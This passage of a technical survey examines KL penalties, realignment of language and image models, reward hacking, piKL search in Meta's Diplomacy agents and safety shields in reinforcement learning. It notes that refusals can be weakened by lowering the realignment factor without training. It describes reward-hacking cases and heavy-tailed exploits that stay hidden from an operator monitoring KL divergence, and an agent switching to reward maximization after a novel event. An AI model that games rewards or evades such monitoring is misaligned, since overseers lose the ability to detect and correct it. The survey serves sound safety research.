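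The quality of the text can drop at high values of s. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a version of PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. The model invented extra claims at s = 0.011, mostly kept to the given arguments at s = 2, and copied them word for word and inserted stray characters at s = 5. One likely cause of the problems at high s is that realignment adds s times the difference between the two models' logits to the reference logits, so any error in that difference grows in proportion to s.

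Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for each response. An operator can avoid this by mixing the weights instead of the logits, which produces one network:

θ_s = s · θ_β + (1 - s) · θ_ref

Here θ stands for all of a network's weights. A network's logits aren't a linear function of its weights, so mixing weights differs from mixing logits. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with public weights, by having GPT-4 score its answers to questions from 1 to 10. Weight mixing worked, but not as well as logit mixing.

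They also suggest using realignment to find a promising setting and then retraining only at that setting. For Zephyr, scores stayed near their peak at s = 0.5, so they retrained it with β = 0.2 instead of 0.1. The new model averaged 7.23 against the original's 7.37 and kept more of the reference model's skill at school mathematics. This gives the operator a single network that takes the normal amount of compute to run, but it requires another training run.

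### What realignment can't recover

Realignment requires the reference model's logits, but Liu and colleagues point out that many developers of open-weight models publish both base and fine-tuned versions.

The derivation also assumes that training reached the best possible policy for its objective. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical algorithms optimize only approximations of the KL-penalized objective. If training fell short, the logarithm of π_β/π_ref still defines an implied reward, and s still adjusts the strength of the penalty relative to it. But that reward also includes the other effects of training on the model, such as unintended changes in its behavior.

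A cautious training run can also leave a good response unexplored. If the reference policy writes an excellent answer once in a million attempts, the model may never produce it during training, and so not learn that it earns a high reward. In the simplest case, the ratio of the answer's trained probability to its reference probability stays at 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. A model trained with a weak penalty from the start would move away from the reference policy, sample different responses and perhaps find the answer. Realignment extrapolates from what the cautious model learned, so it can't replace that exploration. Full recovery is therefore most plausible where the cautious run sampled the valuable behaviour often enough to learn its reward.

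### The same method in image generators

Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, extended realignment to diffusion models, which make an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many steps. At each step, the model produces a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over slightly cleaner images. Multiplying powers of two Gaussians gives another Gaussian, and when both have the same variance its mean is

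s · μ_β + (1 - s) · μ_ref

so the means take the place of the logits. Manujith and colleagues warn that above s = 1 the formula for the variance may stop giving a valid answer. With equal variances, though, the formula returns the same variance whatever s is, so the weaker results they found above 1 probably have another cause, such as the step-by-step approximation.

They trained SDXL, a public image generator, at six penalty strengths from β = 500 to β = 10,000, used each model to imitate the others, and scored images for 500 prompts. For s between 0 and 1, the average error was 0.15% on PickScore and 0.27% on HPS v2, two measures of human preference, and 0.43% on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

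Those percentages make the method look better than it is, because the scores hardly vary between penalty strengths. The average PickScore error was about a quarter of the standard deviation of the scores. In one comparison above s = 1, realignment moved the model's score further from the target. The models trained at β = 2,000 and β = 1,000 scored 0.2313 and 0.2314 on PickScore, but the first scored 0.2296 after the researchers realigned it to imitate the second.

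Manujith and colleagues also used the method to add caution. They took three models trained with penalties so weak that their images showed reward hacking, mostly as extreme colour and contrast, and realigned each towards a healthy model trained at β = 2,000. They measured the remaining difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike.

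| Original β | Realignment factor s | FID before | FID after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.125 | 72.98 | 50.71 | 30.5% |
| 500 | 0.25 | 61.61 | 47.13 | 23.5% |
| 750 | 0.375 | 50.04 | 48.43 | 3.2% |

All three hacked models ended at roughly the same distance from the healthy model. Even two batches from a single model would be some distance apart, because a comparison of finite samples never gives zero, so these distances don't measure how much reward hacking was left. The method changed the badly hacked models a good deal and the mildly hacked one very little.

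Realignment saves the most compute when developers want to compare many penalty strengths. Training SDXL at one value of β took about 336 GPU-hours, so trying ten values by realigning a single model saves about 90% of the training compute. However, generating each image then requires predictions from two models at every step.

### When the reference policy is the less careful model

Lowering s moves the model closer to its reference policy, which makes it more conservative but not necessarily more careful about harm. Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr how to make a fake credit card. At s = 0, where only the reference model answered, it gave instructions. At s = 1/6 it refused to condone crime but offered a general overview, and at s = 1 it advised against the idea and warned of legal consequences. At a much higher setting it still warned the user, but in increasingly garbled text.

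The reference model was trained to imitate examples of helpful answers. Later training on preferences taught the model to refuse, and the KL penalty limited how far that training could move it from the reference. A stronger penalty would have preserved more of the reference model's tendency to help with the crime. Because the penalty preserves whatever the reference policy does, an operator needs to decide which behaviour to keep before choosing which way to move s. Anyone with both sets of weights can also weaken a model's refusals by turning s down, without any training.

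### Reasoning models trained without a KL term

Some developers now omit the KL penalty when they train models to reason through long problems. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for this kind of training, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because these models have to move far from their starting point anyway. It also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and -1 for anything else. This rule is less prone to the errors a KL penalty normally guards against.

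The penalty may still be useful for other reasons. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without it, and a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to fix the problem. The researchers suspected this might be specific to their spatial reasoning tasks. A penalty this small did not stop reward hacking. The model sometimes left its reasoning section empty and gave only an answer. When the researchers rewarded longer output, it padded its responses with extra empty sections.

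If a model was trained with no KL term, realignment can't estimate what training at some other β would have produced, because the original coefficient was zero and zero divided by any s is still zero. An operator can still mix the model's logits with those of its starting point, but this only adjusts the penalty on the implied reward described above.

With right-or-wrong rewards, that implied reward may be a poor guide to the real one. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a model that always gives the same correct answer gets the same reward as one that spreads its probability over every correct answer. Reward alone doesn't favor either model, but a KL penalty favors whichever is closer to the reference model. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy becomes the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the relative frequencies of its right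 answers unchanged.

Real networks usually can't represent that ideal exactly, and Dymetman argues that a very small β then pushes them towards a few answers. In his toy case, three of five answers are correct. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and otherwise stays close to the filtered ideal. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The second policy scores better on the objective when its gain in correctness exceeds β times its extra divergence, which on his figures happens once β falls below about 0.064. He links this to a pattern in recent reasoning models, which solve more problems than their base models on the first try but sometimes fewer over many tries.

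Logit mixing is a poor way to reverse such a collapse. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer a probability of 0.2 and training has cut it to one in a million. At s = 0.5, the mixture multiplies the square roots of the two probabilities, which gives the answer a weight of about 0.0004 before rescaling. A response needs a reasonably high probability under both models to be likely in the mixture, so the operator has to bring s close to zero to restore the lost variety, which also removes most of the effect of training.

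### Does the penalty prevent reward hacking?

An adjustable penalty is most useful if it is stronger when the risk is higher. Liu and colleagues describe 2020 experiments by Stiennon and colleagues in which human raters at first preferred summaries from models that had moved further from the reference, then liked them less as the models overfitted the reward. The five-action table shows the same rise and fall.

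*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the pattern depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. The paper treats the proxy reward as true value plus error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, but no more true value than the reference policy.

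If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can exploit it while keeping the KL divergence close to zero by very occasionally choosing an extreme response. Suppose a policy gives responses with an error above one million once in 100,000 attempts. This adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward. If the reference policy exceeds an error of t with probability 1/t², a heavy tail, the change raises the KL divergence by about 0.00015 nats. If that probability is instead e^(-t), a light tail, the same change raises it by about 10 nats. An operator who monitors the divergence would therefore see nothing wrong in the heavy-tailed case.

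Heavy-tailed rewards also undermine realignment. Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference policy's responses, and it is infinite at every β when the reward is heavy-tailed. The optimal policy that realignment is meant to reproduce then doesn't exist. A real model has a limited response length, so Z is finite in practice, but a few extreme responses could dominate it.

Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. They checked whether this case applies to two open reward models. Rewards for 16,000 responses from a chat model appeared light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that a reward model overrated. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required about 13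 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

These results make the heavy-tailed failure look unlikely for the reward models tested, and an upper limit on the reward rules it out. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that ordinary training would find the policies in their proof. But they think errors are probably not independent of true value in practice, so the reassuring theorem may not apply either. Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed penalizing changes in the situations an agent visits instead of changes in its actions, but Kwa and colleagues say a KL penalty on those situations has the same weakness.

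Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a problem with the reference policy in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Developers would like an agent to stay close to people they trust, but they only have a model that imitates those people. A good imitator has to allow for behaviour it hasn't seen. If it gives a small probability to an action the people would never take, an agent that copies it perfectly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite KL divergence from the people.

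In their theoretical setting, the imitator considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. One explanation is that people act normally until some new kind of event occurs and then do whatever earns the most reward. Past data can't contradict it, because the event has never happened. If the extra condition takes 20 bits to describe, the imitator must give this explanation about a millionth of the weight it gives the normal one. After the event, an agent could switch to maximizing reward and add at most about 14 nats to its total KL divergence from the imitator, no matter how long it continued. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

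Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument using Mixtral, an open language model, as both teacher and student. They trained the teacher by rewarding positive sentiment in the student's replies, and gave it a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation. They had first tried the usual penalty with a fixed coefficient, but it was either too weak to matter once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy or too strong for the teacher to learn anything.

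With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral (0.5 out of 1). The teacher used most of its budget to start this pattern and very little to continue it. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7% of comparisons, and to the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7%.

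With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the imitator does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations consists of repeated silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the imitator. Longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of empty replies, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total divergence. Because switching to such a strategy adds to the divergence only once, relaxing the penalty enough to allow a slightly larger budget could let the agent follow a harmful strategy for the rest of the task.

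Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If the true model is in the set, an agent within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the trusted people. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. Cohen and colleagues could not test the idea because nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator, or a good approximation of one, at the scale of a language model.

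## Where did the caution sit in the Diplomacy agents?

Researchers at Meta and their collaborators built agents for the board game Diplomacy that apply a KL penalty when choosing a move. The penalty's weight is a number in the search procedure, and the strongest of these agents use one value on the first turn and another for the rest of the game. But the search also depends on two neural networks, which usually learned under some form of caution, and changing the penalty's weight does not change those networks.

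### Why self-play fits badly with human players

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Each turn, all players reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move, support another unit or carry an army across water. An action is a set of orders for all of a player's units, and a player often has more than 10^20 to choose from. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. In a draw, players share the score based on the supply centres they hold, so seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

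Most successful attacks need support from a second unit, and the support order must match the attack exactly. Two players who would both gain from attacking a third still have to coordinate who attacks and who supports. Either arrangement works if both players expect it. An agent that has only played against copies of itself may settle on arrangements that no human would expect.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play, without human games. It averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, which has no allies to coordinate with. It did much worse with seven players. The researchers placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another. These agents included SearchBot, an older one that looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games.

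| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

Even two runs of the same training method produced agents that were a poor fit for each other. A reference policy that imitates humans therefore serves a different purpose here than in the earlier examples. The rules of Diplomacy define the final score, so designers have little reason to fear that it differs from what they want. They keep the agent close to human play mainly because it plays with and against humans.

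### A KL penalty inside the search

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, called piKL. Before each turn, a proposal network trained on human games suggests up to 30 likely actions for each player. A value network, also trained on human games, estimates how well each player will do after a given combination of actions. The search then runs many rounds. In each round, every simulated player picks one of its candidate actions, compares how well each candidate would have done against the other players' picks, and shifts towards the better ones.

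Each simulated player i maximizes

u_i(π_i, π_-i) - λ · KL(π_i ‖ π_ref)

where u_i is the player's expected reward, π_-i stands for the other players' policies and π_ref is the human-imitation policy, which the Diplomacy papers call the anchor policy. The planning coefficient λ sets the price of departing from it. In each round, the player chooses action a with probability

π(a) ∝ exp((Q(a) + λ · log π_ref(a)) / (κ + λ))

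Q(a) is the average reward action a would have earned in the rounds so far, and κ is a temperature that shrinks over the rounds. When κ becomes negligible, the formula reduces to π_ref(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the same solution as for a KL penalty in training, with λ in place of β. Because the agent repeats the calculation every turn, an operator can change λ between turns.

The formula shows how strong a given λ is. If human players choose one action a hundred times less often than another, the search makes the two equally likely when the rarer action's expected reward is λ · log 100 higher, whatever the value of κ. If rewards are shares of the final score, from 0 to 1, the required advantage is as follows:

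| Planning coefficient λ | Extra expected score the rarer action needs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 4.6 percentage points |
| 0.001 | 0.46 percentage points |
| 0.0001 | 0.046 percentage points |

Setting λ to zero removes the human policy from the formula, but that was only one of three ways human play shaped the choices of the agents that Jacob and colleagues built. The human policy still supplied the list of candidates, and the value network's estimates of positions were still based on what had happened in human games.

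### Strength and human likeness at different settings

Jacob and colleagues measured how often the agents' most probable orders matched those of human players in 226 games held out from training. They also played each agent against six copies of the imitation policy in 700 games.

With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. Without any penalty (λ = 0), the search scored well but predicted human orders poorly. With λ = 0.001, it beat the unpenalized search by about 5% in score and about 6% in prediction accuracy. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.001 would have made the agent stronger but somewhat less like a human player. Lowering it further to zero would have made the agent slightly weaker and even less like a human player.

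The advantage in strength is small. In games between agents drawn at random from a pool of eight, the agent with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% and a similar agent with no penalty averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. This gap suggests a real advantage but could be due to chance.

If the advantage is real, one likely reason is that a single λ governs every player in the simulation. Setting λ to zero means the agent is no longer held to human habits, but it also makes the agent plan as if its six opponents had no such habits, which is a poor forecast when those opponents imitate humans. The experiment changed both at once, so we can't tell from it how much the agent would have gained or lost from relaxing only its own caution.

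In chess, Jacob and colleagues found that a moderate departure from the imitation policy can bring an agent closer to the people it imitates. A network trained on the games of players rated about 1900 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adding a search that stayed moderately close to the network raised this to 54.3%, while the search least constrained by the network, of those they tested, lowered it to 52.4%. Strong players plan ahead, and pure imitation reproduces that planning badly. Distance from the reference policy is therefore an imperfect measure of distance from human behaviour, as Cohen and colleagues argued on other grounds.

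### One setting for the agent and another for everyone else

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, separated the agent's own caution from its forecast of other players. Their algorithm, DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), replaces the single λ with a distribution of values. In every round of the search, it draws a λ for each simulated player, so the agent plans for a mixture of players. Those with a high λ stick closely to human habits, while those with a low λ mostly pursue reward. The agent then chooses its own move using a fixed low λ.

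| λ for the agent's own move | λ for the other players | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Imitates humans |
| Zero | Very high | Best response to imitated humans |
| Zero | Zero | Equilibrium among players who only maximize reward |
| Low | A spread from low to high | Diplodocus, the agent in the 2022 paper |

On most turns, Diplodocus draws λ for the simulated players from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and plays its own move with λ = 0.0001. On the first turn it uses a more cautious spread, from 0.01 to about 0.32, and plays with λ = 0.01. The researchers chose these values to make its openings more varied and more like those of human players.

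This is a decision-time setting. The agent's own λ falls by a factor of 100 between the first turn and the second, which reduces the advantage needed by an action a hundred times rarer from 4.6 percentage points to 0.046. Because the agent's λ is separate from the others', an operator can make the agent bolder without making its forecast of human players worse.

### What a lower λ leaves in place

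Diplodocus's proposal and value networks were first trained by imitation on about 46,000 online games. Both then went through self-play in which DiL-piKL search chose the moves. The value network learned to predict the results of that search, and the proposal network learned to predict the search's policy at a randomly drawn λ. The imitation policy in DiL-piKL's penalty stayed fixed throughout.

Diplodocus-Low learned from self-play games in which λ was either 0.0001 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-High from games in which it was either 0.01 or 0.1. Both use the same low values when they play. After the first turn, Diplodocus-High acts with a λ one hundredth of the lowest value used in its self-play. Its proposal network still generates the kinds of action that players with λ of 0.01 or 0.1 would choose, and its value network still estimates positions as if play would continue in that style.

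The search considers at most 30 proposed actions for each player. Lowering λ changes how the agent ranks these actions, but can't add one that the proposal network left out.

In the DORA paper, Bakhtin and colleagues describe a game in which such an omission hurt their agent. An early version, playing France in the two-player variant, had an army in Tyrolia, next to Austrian supply centres. Austria had more than four million valid actions, and exactly two of them would dislodge the army and block its retreat to the east. The proposal network generated neither, so the agent rated its position highly and ordered another unit into the one province where the army could still have retreated. Human opponents quickly found the winning reply and destroyed the army. When the researchers added that reply to the list of candidates, the agent rated its position lower and became less likely to block its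 own retreat.

A KL penalty did not cause this mistake, and changing λ could not have corrected it, but the agent can search for missing candidates while it plays. The search takes the best candidates so far, randomly changes the orders of units in one small area of the map and keeps any change that improves the result. This requires evaluating thousands of additional actions each turn. In the two-player game, the search raised one model's average score to 0.59 against an identical opponent without it, where 0.50 would be even. An adversary trained specifically to beat the finished DORA won 90.5% of its games, and 85.8% when DORA used the extra search.

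Bakhtin and colleagues explain why searching harder during play isn't enough. By the time the agent reaches the dangerous position, it may be too late to avoid the loss. The value network has to rate the position as bad several moves earlier. If the network learned from games in which nobody found the winning reply, it will keep steering the agent there. The researchers solved the problem by also running the search for new actions during training. After training, DORA finds the Austrian reply without extra search because its proposal network has learned it.

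### Holding the search fixed and changing the weights

The DORA paper also reports tests of several agents against six copies of SearchBot, which give a rough measure of how much each network contributes. All the agents in the next table have the same network architecture, and none uses a KL penalty. The self-play networks started from human games, and during their training the human-imitation policy always supplied the list of candidate actions.

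| Source of proposed actions | Source of value estimates | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Human games (no search) | None | 2.1% |
| Human games | Human games | 13.9% |
| Human games | Self-play | 25.7% |
| Self-play | Self-play | 36.3% |

An operator who sets λ to zero but keeps networks trained only on human games gets the agent in the second row. It is far stronger than plain imitation, but it scores 22 points less than the agent in the last row, whose search is no bolder. Replacing the human value network with one trained by self-play closes about half of that gap, and replacing the proposal network in the same way closes the rest. Part of the gap comes from additional training of any kind, so the table doesn't isolate the harm done by cautious training. It does show that an agent whose search has no penalty can still score less than half of what it could.

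Bolder training did not always help either. When the researchers let the list of candidates change during self-play, the score after 100,000 updates was 20.5%, compared with 34.3% when the list stayed tied to the human policy. Longer training also lowered the score, from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 28.4% after 300,000, even with the list tied to the human policy. The networks were probably drifting towards conventions that SearchBot did not share.

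Bakhtin and colleagues made a similar comparison for Diplodocus. They gave several agents the same search settings at play time, including λ, and varied only how the networks had been trained, so differences in the results came from the weights. Diplodocus-High scored well against six human-like opponents, and its proposal network still predicted human moves well. DORA, and a version of DORA that started from human networks and then trained without a penalty, did far worse on both measures.

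The researchers also held the weights fixed and changed the search. With networks trained only on human games, switching from an unpenalized search to DiL-piKL made little or no difference to scores against a mixed population of agents. With networks trained through self-play under DiL-piKL, the same switch raised scores substantially, so removing the penalty from a finished Diplodocus agent would make it weaker. This comparison has the same limitation as the earlier one, because the unpenalized search also dropped the forecast that other players would behave like humans.

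Because of these interactions, an operator can't judge a λ setting separately from the networks it acts on. A value that doesn't help with one set of weights can help a lot with another.

### The human tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues ran 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six humans and one agent, and the humans did not know which player was the agent. Besides the two Diplodocus versions and DORA, the researchers entered BRBot, which had trained with λ = 0 for itself while all the other players only imitated humans. They also measured each agent's average score in games against a fixed population of other agents.

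| Agent | λ during training | Score against humans | Score against other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% ± 4 | 28% ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% ± 4 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | 0 for itself, near-infinite for others | 23% ± 4 | 18% ± 1 |
| DORA | No penalty and no human data | 13% ± 3 | 13% ± 1 |

The figures after the plus-minus signs are standard errors. Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than every human who played more than two games. They ranked first and third by Elo rating, which adjusts for opponents' strength and starting position, among the 43 participants with at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the error margins are too large to show that Diplodocus outperforms the best humans, or to separate it clearly from BRBot on the tournament results alone. The gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is four points,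 with a standard error of nearly six, and only DORA is clearly behind.

The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is much clearer in their scores against other agents. However, five of those eight agents choose their moves with DiL-piKL, the search that Diplodocus trained with. This may have favoured Diplodocus, whose networks had learned from such opponents.

The two Diplodocus versions are the closest thing to a test of recovery. They have the same architecture and the same λ during play, but Diplodocus-High trained under more caution. If cautious training had left a deficit that a low λ couldn't repair, Diplodocus-High should have scored worse, but it didn't in either set of results. However, Diplodocus-Low also trained partly with λ = 0.1, so it doesn't show how an agent with no caution in training would score. The agents that trained with no penalty did much worse than either version, so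 in seven-player Diplomacy there was no higher score for the relaxed agent to recover. That depends on the game. In the two-player variant, DORA reached a superhuman level with no human data, and an agent held close to human play might well have fallen short of it.

Three expert players reviewed seven anonymized games by each agent and noticed differences between the two versions despite their equal scores. One called Diplodocus-High practical and boring, and another wrote that it kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had turned it down. Diplodocus-Low seemed more aggressive, and one expert thought it reconsidered its alliances every turn. Two of the three considered Diplodocus-Low the strongest agent, while the third preferred Diplodocus-High and judged Diplodocus-Low very weak. Each expert saw different games, which may explain some of this disagreement. Any real differences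 between the versions come from the weights, since both search in the same way.

Meta's Diplomacy team later used piKL in Cicero, an agent for the full game, in which players negotiate through written messages. The team reported in *Science* in 2022 that Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an anonymous online league. Cicero's reference policy predicted moves from both the conversation and the board. Lowering λ in such an agent would let its moves depart further from how people usually play and from what they expect after talking to it.

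## What happens when a safety shield is loosened or removed?

A shield sits outside the policy and blocks or replaces unsafe actions, much like the filters around a deployed language model. An operator can switch it off without changing the network's weights, so it looks easy to reverse, but how the agent then behaves depends largely on whether the shield was active during training.

A shield can also block actions based on their consequences instead of their rarity, which the methods in earlier sections can't do. In the five-action example, a shield that blocks E leaves D available, so an agent that maximizes the proxy reward gets a true value of 4, more than any quantilizer or KL penalty achieved. However, someone has to describe the harm in advance.

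### How a shield is computed

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield from a safety specification and a model of the environment. The specification states what must never happen, in a formal language for describing events over time. For example, the water in a tank must never fall below one litre, or a valve must never close within three seconds of opening. The model lists the situations that could follow each action. It can leave out details that don't affect safety, but it has to allow for everything the real environment might do.

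The computation treats the problem as a game between the agent and its environment, which the agent wins by never entering an unsafe state. A program marks the unsafe states as lost. It then marks any state from which the environment can force the agent into a lost one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The agent can stay safe indefinitely from any remaining state. The shield permits every action that keeps the agent among those states and blocks the rest.

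This makes the shield act well before anything goes wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, because once it is moving too fast to stop in time, it can't avoid going over, even though it is still on the road.

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, while a post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and overwrites only unsafe choices. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, note that preemptive shields need a learning algorithm that can account for forbidden actions. Post-posed shields work with any algorithm, but can bias what the agent learns. Suppose an agent proposes to drive off a cliff, the shield brakes instead, and the algorithm credits the safe outcome to the proposal. The agent then has no reason to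 stop proposing it, and will drive off the cliff once the shield is gone.

### Loosening a shield with a risk threshold

In many environments every action carries some risk, so a shield has to permit a certain amount. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) · p_min(s')

where P(s' | s, a) is the probability that s' comes next and p_min(s') is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from there. The shield permits an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold δ. If every action exceeds δ, the shield permits only the least risky ones.

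Their software computes all the risks once, before training, and stores them. The shield applies the threshold δ only afterwards, by comparing it with the stored risks. An operator can therefore loosen the shield by changing that one number, and at δ = 1 the shield blocks nothing.

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so risk can build up over a task, as it does when a quantilizer makes many choices in a row. Suppose an agent walking along a ledge has a 1% chance of falling at each step, but could always move to safety on the next one. A shield with δ = 0.01 permits each step, and over 100 steps the agent has a 63% chance of falling. If the chance per step were 0.1%, the chance of falling over 100 steps would be about 10%.

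*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) also describes a relative threshold, which permits an action if its risk is at most some multiple of the lowest risk available. This adapts well to dangerous situations, where a fixed limit might rule out every action. But if one of the available actions has no risk, raising the multiple doesn't loosen the shield, because any multiple of zero is zero and the shield still permits only risk-free actions.

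Pranger and Könighofer tested fixed thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in an extended version of MiniGrid, a library of simple grid worlds. The agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for slipping into the lava. At both thresholds, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. Agents without a shield eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Each result is an average of five runs.

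The researchers trained a separate agent for each threshold, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone changes an agent's threshold after training. An agent trained at 0.001 would have had almost no experience with actions whose risks were between 0.001 and 0.01. Raising the threshold to 0.01 would make those actions available immediately, but the policy might ignore them or use them badly.

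### A shield that loosens as it learns

A shield may also be too strict because its designers know too little about the environment. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, address this with a shield that becomes more permissive as measurements come in. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. In the simplest version, the shield permits the train to accelerate only if

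x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

Here x is the train's position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate and T the longest time until its next decision. The left-hand side is where the train would stop if it accelerated for all of T and then braked.

In an invented example, a train travels at 20 metres per second, accelerates at 1 m/s² and makes a decision every second. If its brakes are guaranteed to achieve only 0.5 m/s², the shield lets the train accelerate only when it has at least 461.5 metres left. If measurements show that the brakes achieve at least 0.8 m/s², about 296 metres is enough.

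Measurements are noisy, so a new estimate could be too optimistic. Feng and colleagues give the shield a safety budget ε, the total probability of error that the designers will accept. Each statistical update of the estimates uses up part of this budget. When it runs out, the shield stops loosening and keeps its latest estimates. The agent stays safe with probability at least 1 - ε, as long as the initial estimates are valid and the models of the environment and the measurement noise are correct. The estimated quantities also have to stay as the model describes them. If the brakes wore out during a journey, for example, the earlier measurements would make the shield too permissive.

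The researchers compared agents with this shield, agents with a fixed version of it and agents with none.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going back and forth over a hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 |
| Train on varied tracks, smoother slopes | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 |
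| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | -5.0 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 |

No agent with either shield crashed. The adaptive shield recovered about 54% of the return lost to the fixed shield in the hill task, 79% and 89% on the varied tracks, and 95% in the aircraft task. In the bridge task, the agent with the adaptive shield did about as well as the one with no shield. The fixed shield made that task impossible, because the robot could never use what it saw to establish that crossing was safe.

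These recovery rates are high, but the agents had trained with a shield that loosened, so they had learned to use the extra freedom. In every task except the hill, the shield also returned to its most cautious estimates at the start of each episode. The results don't show how an agent trained behind a fixed shield would respond if someone loosened it later.

### Removing a shield added after training

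If developers add a shield only at deployment and the agent does no further learning, removing it restores the original policy. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a shield of this kind for agents that store their value estimates in a table. When the agent's plan would become unsafe within a few steps, the shield copies the relevant part of the table and revises the copy using simulated moves. It then chooses an action from the copy and leaves the original table unchanged.

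Removing the shield also brings back the original policy's faults. Jin and colleagues trained an agent in a grid with a clear path to the goal, then tested it with obstacles in the way. Without a shield, the agent followed its old route and hit an obstacle.

The test also shows how much the choice of replacement action matters. A simple shield that stopped the agent before any unsafe move left it stuck in front of the obstacles indefinitely. With the new shield, which checked one step further ahead, the agent got around them in about 6% more steps than the shortest safe route. An operator who saw the first agent stuck might conclude that the shield had to be removed, when a better replacement rule would have solved the problem without any loss of safety.

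### Removing a shield that was there during training

A shield used in training affects the weights by changing what the agent experiences. It can help the agent find rewards that it would otherwise rarely reach. But it also prevents the agent from experiencing the results of blocked actions, so the agent may never learn to avoid them by itself.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2022) studied both effects in six grid tasks where the agent can't fully observe its situation. In one task, the agent has to find its way out of a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started. An agent that moved at random hit a trap after about 12 steps. With a shield, it couldn't hit a trap, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average.

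In the removal test, agents trained behind a shield for 1,000 episodes. The shield was then either switched off at once or phased out by applying it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. The agents kept learning in both cases. The table gives the number of safety violations during and after learning across 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks. An episode can contain at most one violation.

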